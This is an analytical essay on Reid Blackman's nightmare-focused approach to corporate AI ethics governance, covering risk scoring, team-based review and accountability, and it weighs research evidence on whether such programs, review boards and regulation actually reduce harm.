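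| Safeguards | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| The agent looks up product claims in the manufacturer's specifications | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| A product manager also approves every safety claim | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The data scientist suggested the first safeguard and the product manager the second. Blackman divides the work the same way. A data scientist can make hallucinations rarer by having a model look up facts, but can't eliminate them. The person who runs the business knows where a human check would help, but neither of them can lower the risk enough alone.

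The human check has to suit the agent's speed. If the agent writes a different email to each customer, the product manager can't read all 200,000. She can instead approve a list of safety statements and have the software block all others. She also needs training, because people tend to trust computer output that sounds confident (automation bias), and she might approve a false statement that reads well.

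An agent that constantly misspells customers' names would also score 5, with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 1, but nobody should treat that as equal to a small chance of a death. The retailer could require a senior manager's approval whenever the impact is 5, whatever the total. Blackman gives clients the method but leaves them to make such decisions, including what their nightmares are and how much risk to accept.

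### Starting small

A department can have its own ENC team, whose main job is to help the project teams. An HR team, for example, might keep an inventory of known nightmares and a library of safeguards, arrange special training, or bring project leaders together every month or quarter. It may also set some rules. Blackman calls this approach "cascading enablement as opposed to cascading rule-giving".

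A company can try all this in a ten-week pilot with two or three teams, and stop if it doesn't help. Gallagher says a pilot takes six to ten weeks. Blackman points out that nobody can pilot a company-wide policy this way, because designing one takes a year or more. He has a financial interest in the comparison, since he now sells training in the method through his course site, The Ethical Nightmare Challenge, but the method does have the practical advantage that an HR director can start without waiting for the board.

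Companies can keep much of what they built under the standard approach. The new teams use existing policies and send the cases they can't resolve to the risk board. Training, monitoring and the mix of professions also carry over. In Blackman's older terms, each team now starts with content, meaning the particular ways things could go wrong, and then builds the structure it needs to deal with them.

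Somebody still has to decide which projects get a team. Blackman would form one for an obviously risky project and not for a minor one, but if nearly every agent is high-risk, few projects will be minor. A company with 300 agents would have 1,500 to 2,400 team places to fill. People could sit on several teams, and a good inventory would save them time, but the bottleneck could move from the committee to the staff. Employees also build agents of their own that no team hears about, so Blackman would train everyone in the three questions.

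### Is avoiding the worst too low a bar?

A company could avoid every nightmare on its list and still treat people badly in smaller ways. Suppose a bank's agent wrongly adds $10 in fees to each of 100,000 accounts. No customer suffers a disaster, but the bank has taken $1 million it isn't owed. A team would put this near the bottom of its list if it scored the impact on one customer, but much higher if it scored the total.

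Blackman's case for starting with the worst is mostly practical. Executives give contradictory answers when he asks what fair AI looks like, but they agree much more easily on what would be terrible. He admits that as an ethicist he was used to describing the good, and says the idea seemed obvious once he thought of it. Aircraft engineers already look for ways a plane could fail and try to prevent them.

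However, agreeing on a nightmare doesn't always settle what to do about it. In one of Blackman's examples, an HR department discovers that its AI has systematically kept women over 40 from getting interviews. Everyone in the room would want to prevent that, but they would still need a measure of fairness to decide how large a gap counts as the nightmare. Blackman once gave the choice of measure to the ethics committee. He now gives it to the ENC team and no longer insists that an ethicist help.

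An AI governance executive at a financial services company asked Blackman to replace the word "nightmares" with something less negative. He thinks that would be a mistake, because a company can't solve a problem it won't name. He adds that employees already know AI can go wrong, and that they will use AI more willingly if the company admits this and shows them what to do.

### Who speaks for people outside the company?

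The review board that Blackman proposed in 2021 had at least one member from outside the company. The only outsider he mentions for an ENC team is the vendor's representative, who wants to make the sale, and he doesn't include job applicants or customers. When he imagines an executive describing a nightmare, the executive mentions angry investors. A team that thinks this way may overlook a wrong that investors never hear about, which was Downes's worry about the original program. Blackman's three questions allow a team to invite an outsider but don't require it.

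Teams will also miss some harms because nobody thinks of them. Blackman relies partly on a mix of team members to reduce this risk, since a marketer may foresee customers misreading a message in ways a data scientist may not. His training also covers problems common to many AI systems, such as bias, hallucinations and cascading failures. Monitoring should catch some of the remaining harms, but only those that show up in data somebody thought to collect. The complaints channel from his 2020 program would help catch others.

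### Who is accountable?

Blackman wants front-line teams to take on more of the accountability, provided they have the education and tools for it. He says there is no general answer to who is at fault when an AI agent causes harm. He compares it to a helicopter crash, which could be caused by the design, the manufacture, the maintenance or the pilot. Similarly, an agent may fail because of the company that made the language model, the staff who modified it or the supplier of a connected tool. The person who approved the launch is responsible for a reckless or negligent decision, but not for a failure that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

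That seems fair to the person who signs, but his design lacks the safeguards that let investigators trace a helicopter crash. Manufacturers, mechanics and pilots have fixed duties and must keep records, and the investigators don't work for the airline. An ENC team scores its own project, often with a launch date approaching, and the member who runs the business wants the product. If the team scores a nightmare as a 2 when it deserves a 4, the risk board may never see the case.

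Blackman's teams can help by keeping their worksheets, which at least record who foresaw what. A company could also have someone outside the project check a sample of the scores. Since Blackman lets companies keep their policies, a company would be wise to keep a short one listing what no team may approve.

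## Is there evidence that such structures reduce harm?

Researchers have learned a fair amount about whether companies have ethics committees or ENC teams and whether staff do what these groups ask, but very little about whether the companies then wrong fewer people. A good result on one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. For example, a supermarket's ethics committee might never see the company's hiring tool, or it might study the tool carefully and choose safeguards that don't work.

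### Blackman's own evidence

Blackman relies mostly on what he has seen with clients. His firm designs AI ethics programs and training for companies such as Amazon, Kraft Heinz and US Bank, according to Metaverse Safety Week's *Reid Blackman*. He is therefore judging his own products when he says what works.

Blackman is fairly candid about his results. He told People Managing People that his firm had been very successful with some clients and less so with others. For years he also rejected as false the popular sales claim that AI ethics makes a company go faster, though he would have sold more by repeating it. He now thinks the claim has some truth for AI agents, because anyone can see how badly they could go wrong. He has also called his own earlier program broken, which is unusual for a consultant, though he had a replacement to offer.

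Consultants see firsthand when a policy stalls, so their client work is good evidence about the obstacles an ethics program faces. It is much weaker evidence about whether the program reduces harm, because they can't see what would have happened at the same company without their help.

In 2026 Blackman argued that measuring compliance doesn't show whether a company's procedures work. He would rather count the nightmares the company has avoided. That measure is closer to what matters, but nobody can observe a disaster that didn't happen, and disasters are rare even at firms that do nothing to prevent them.

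Suppose a firm with no controls has a 2% chance of a disaster each year. Its chance of five clean years is

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

If a program halves the yearly risk, the chance of five clean years rises only to about 95%. An executive who initially thought the program equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing should, after five clean years, put the chance that it works at about 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to follow roughly 475 firms with the program and 475 without it for five years.

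Nightmare scores don't solve this problem, because an ENC team that lowers a score from 20 to 5 is forecasting what its safeguards will do. The ten-week pilot doesn't solve it either. The company judges the pilot by asking the teams what they thought of it. Their opinions are useful, but ten weeks is too short to show whether the risk of disaster has fallen, since a firm with a 2% yearly risk has a 99.6% chance of getting through any ten weeks without one.

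A company could learn more from small errors that happen often. Suppose its agents send 200 emails a month to the wrong person. The company could pick half its teams at random, require their agents to confirm each recipient, and compare the two halves after a month or two. This would test whether one safeguard reduces harm from one kind of mistake, but it wouldn't show whether the teams had overlooked something worse.

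### Do companies have these structures, and do staff follow them?

The broadest evidence is a review of 161 studies of people doing AI ethics work in companies, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). In the earlier studies, a few motivated employees usually did this work on their own initiative, and some developers discovered bias "by happenstance". Studies from 2023 onward describe dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and cross-functional oversight boards. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too had noticed AI ethics becoming more important. So companies have built a good deal of what Blackman recommended in 2020.

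More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI too little support compared with building and releasing products. Rakova and colleagues described this problem in 2021, and studies from 2024 and 2025 still report it. Employees say they get too little time to test systems properly, and some fear that their reviews are turning into box-ticking.

More than 120 studies also find that people assigned to the work lack the training for it. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. At such a company, staff run a fairness test, but nobody has decided which measure suits the case.

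The evidence on review boards is also discouraging for Blackman's first design. In 2021 he proposed boards inspired by medical ones, and in 2024 Hadley and colleagues proposed similar "algorithm review boards". Deng and colleagues report that such boards remain fairly rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI, though their findings don't make the industry look good. A bigger limitation is that 106 of the studies used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and people who agree to talk about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems rather than generative AI, so they are better evidence about the standard approach than about ENC teams working on agents.

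For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on three governance meetings and eight project meetings at a technology organisation that wanted all its staff to adopt responsible AI processes. They had planned to help improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found a more pressing problem: staff felt disconnected from these tools and resisted using them. Blackman met the same resistance from department heads. In their subtitle, the researchers propose "sticky stories" as a way to engage such staff, which is close to Blackman's idea that a vivid nightmare motivates people better than a procedure.

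Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. It held an international certificate for managing AI responsibly, but in practice AI governance existed mainly in the head of one governance officer, Jarvers himself, and in documents that others rarely used. Ali and colleagues (2023) had found that ethics workers often lack formal authority and must win colleagues over through diplomacy, at some personal risk. Jarvers tried handing the governance problem to the team.

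In a 90-minute workshop, eight employees rated 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act for impact and effort. They liked the requirement to keep logs because logs would also help them trace customers' errors. The company installed a logging system. They placed technical documentation and formal risk management under "Money Pit", meaning high effort and low impact, because they thought these mainly served auditors. One participant said afterwards that governance now seemed less like "a necessary evil", but seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product quality for time and resources.

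The workshop was much like an ENC team's meeting, and it gives Blackman some support because developers took an interest once they could connect a rule to users or to their own work. But his worksheet, which scores likelihood and impact, is also a formal risk process, and busy developers might put it in the Money Pit too. A workshop with eight people at one start-up can't settle that, especially since the person who designed it also evaluated it.

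### Are fewer people harmed?

Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used controlled experiments. The McNamara experiment on codes of ethics measured only what people said they would do. None of this shows that companies with an AI ethics program harm fewer people than similar companies without one.

The existence of committees and completed forms does not by itself show that these structures reduce harm. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and procedures without changing its decisions. They cite Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by building up professional HR departments and formal procedures. These could become detached from any real reform, but courts still treated the procedures as evidence that a firm had been careful.

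In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) analysed 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Companies' own monitoring had caught 24 of them, and the other 456 had come to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits. Companies probably catch a larger share than this, because faults they fix quietly may never appear in the database, but they evidently still miss many that outsiders notice.

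The same analysis offers limited evidence that internal monitoring works. Companies at least partly met the EU AI Act's monitoring requirement in 87.5% of the incidents they caught themselves, against 5.3% of the rest. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used how an incident came to light as one sign of whether the company was monitoring. They also searched news reports for keywords, so a company whose monitoring wasn't reported could be counted as not monitoring.

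Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these records either. The database doesn't show how many systems ran without trouble or which companies had an ethics program, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes gaps between how incidents are defined, monitored and reported. A company that starts a good program might record more incidents at first because it has started looking for them.

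### Do medical review boards protect research subjects?

Blackman modeled his ethics committee on medical review boards, which have had decades to show results. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*, several members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, in June 2020 whether the standards for these boards adequately protected people in clinical trials.

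According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), neither of the two federal agencies that oversee about 2,300 review boards in the United States had assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people. This was partly because there are no validated measures, and partly because boards are only one of several protections. The agencies' inspectors check whether a board follows federal rules. One agency aims to carry out three or four routine inspections a year, and the other averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. GAO later reported that it had closed its recommendation on measuring effectiveness after the agencies consulted experts, although they had not adopted any new measure.

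This complaint dates back to at least 2008, when Coleman and Bouësseau published an article asking how anyone knows research ethics committees "are really working". In 2011, Abbott and Grady reviewed what researchers still needed to learn. The University of Pennsylvania's *Resources* lists both papers. The drawbacks of review boards are easier to see. According to *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review*, scientists complain that boards make inconsistent decisions, and sponsors complain that delays make research more expensive.

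The boards may still prevent harm that is hard to measure, because when a board stops a dangerous trial, there are no injured patients to count. Medicine's record has improved since the Tuskegee study, but consent rules, funders and journals also protect research subjects, so a company can't use that improvement to estimate how much its own committee would achieve.

One of the methods GAO suggested for finding out was to send several boards the same mock proposal and compare their decisions. Companies could adapt this well by giving their ENC teams a description of an invented hiring agent with five serious faults hidden in it. If trained teams found four faults and untrained teams found two, Blackman would have better evidence than any client's testimonial. He could collect it in an afternoon, though it would show only how well teams spot risks, not whether they prevent harm.

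### Can the use of AI be responsible at all?

The linguist Emily M. Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney (2026) object to the idea behind all these programs. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, they criticise people who recognise the harms of AI but still want to leave room for using it responsibly, a position they call an "untenable middle ground". They think people who hold it tend to hear criticism of the technology as an attack on its users, accuse critics of hypocrisy, or complain about their tone. They also think such people point to real needs as if that proved AI could meet them, or credit "AI" with scientific results that came from quite different tools.

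Bender and Muldowney's last complaint is about people who admit that AI is dangerous in general but trust themselves to use it carefully. Blackman has said this about himself. He told People Managing People that he uses AI more than most people he meets, and that he can do so because he knows how it goes wrong and checks what it tells him. Bender and Muldowney ask how such users could know that they are safe. It's a fair question, because users don't know which errors they have missed.

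Blackman has a reasonable answer to part of the critique. Bender and Muldowney want people to look at each technology separately instead of treating "AI" as one thing, and an ENC team does look at one system in one use and can decide not to launch it. He adds that bans don't work for long, and compares a strict ban on generative AI at work to preaching abstinence to teenagers. If employees will use these tools anyway, teaching them to avoid the worst outcomes could do some good. But that defence depends on the teaching reducing harm, and he has no measurements showing that it does.

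Blackman has less to say about harms that begin outside the client's business. Bender and Muldowney are mainly concerned with the systems at large and the companies behind them. A bank can stop its agent from emailing the wrong client without changing how the language model's maker behaves. Bender and Muldowney also want people to ask what need a tool meets and whether something else could meet it. Blackman's three questions don't include this, though a team could easily add it.

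### What outside checks add

The EU AI Act will require companies that provide high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight, monitor systems after launch and report serious incidents. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). An outside auditor doesn't report to the manager who wants to launch the product, and a chief executive can't set aside a law as Axon's set aside his board's advice. But Deng and colleagues point out that evaluators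 aren't truly independent when the company pays them and sets the terms, and Blackman says a company as rich as Meta could pay a $100 million fine out of the "couch cushions". The law could also produce more symbolic compliance, like that of the start-up's developers who dismissed the paperwork meant for auditors. Even so, mandatory incident reports would give regulators a record of failures across many firms, which no single company has, and regulators could use it to see which safeguards go with fewer failures.
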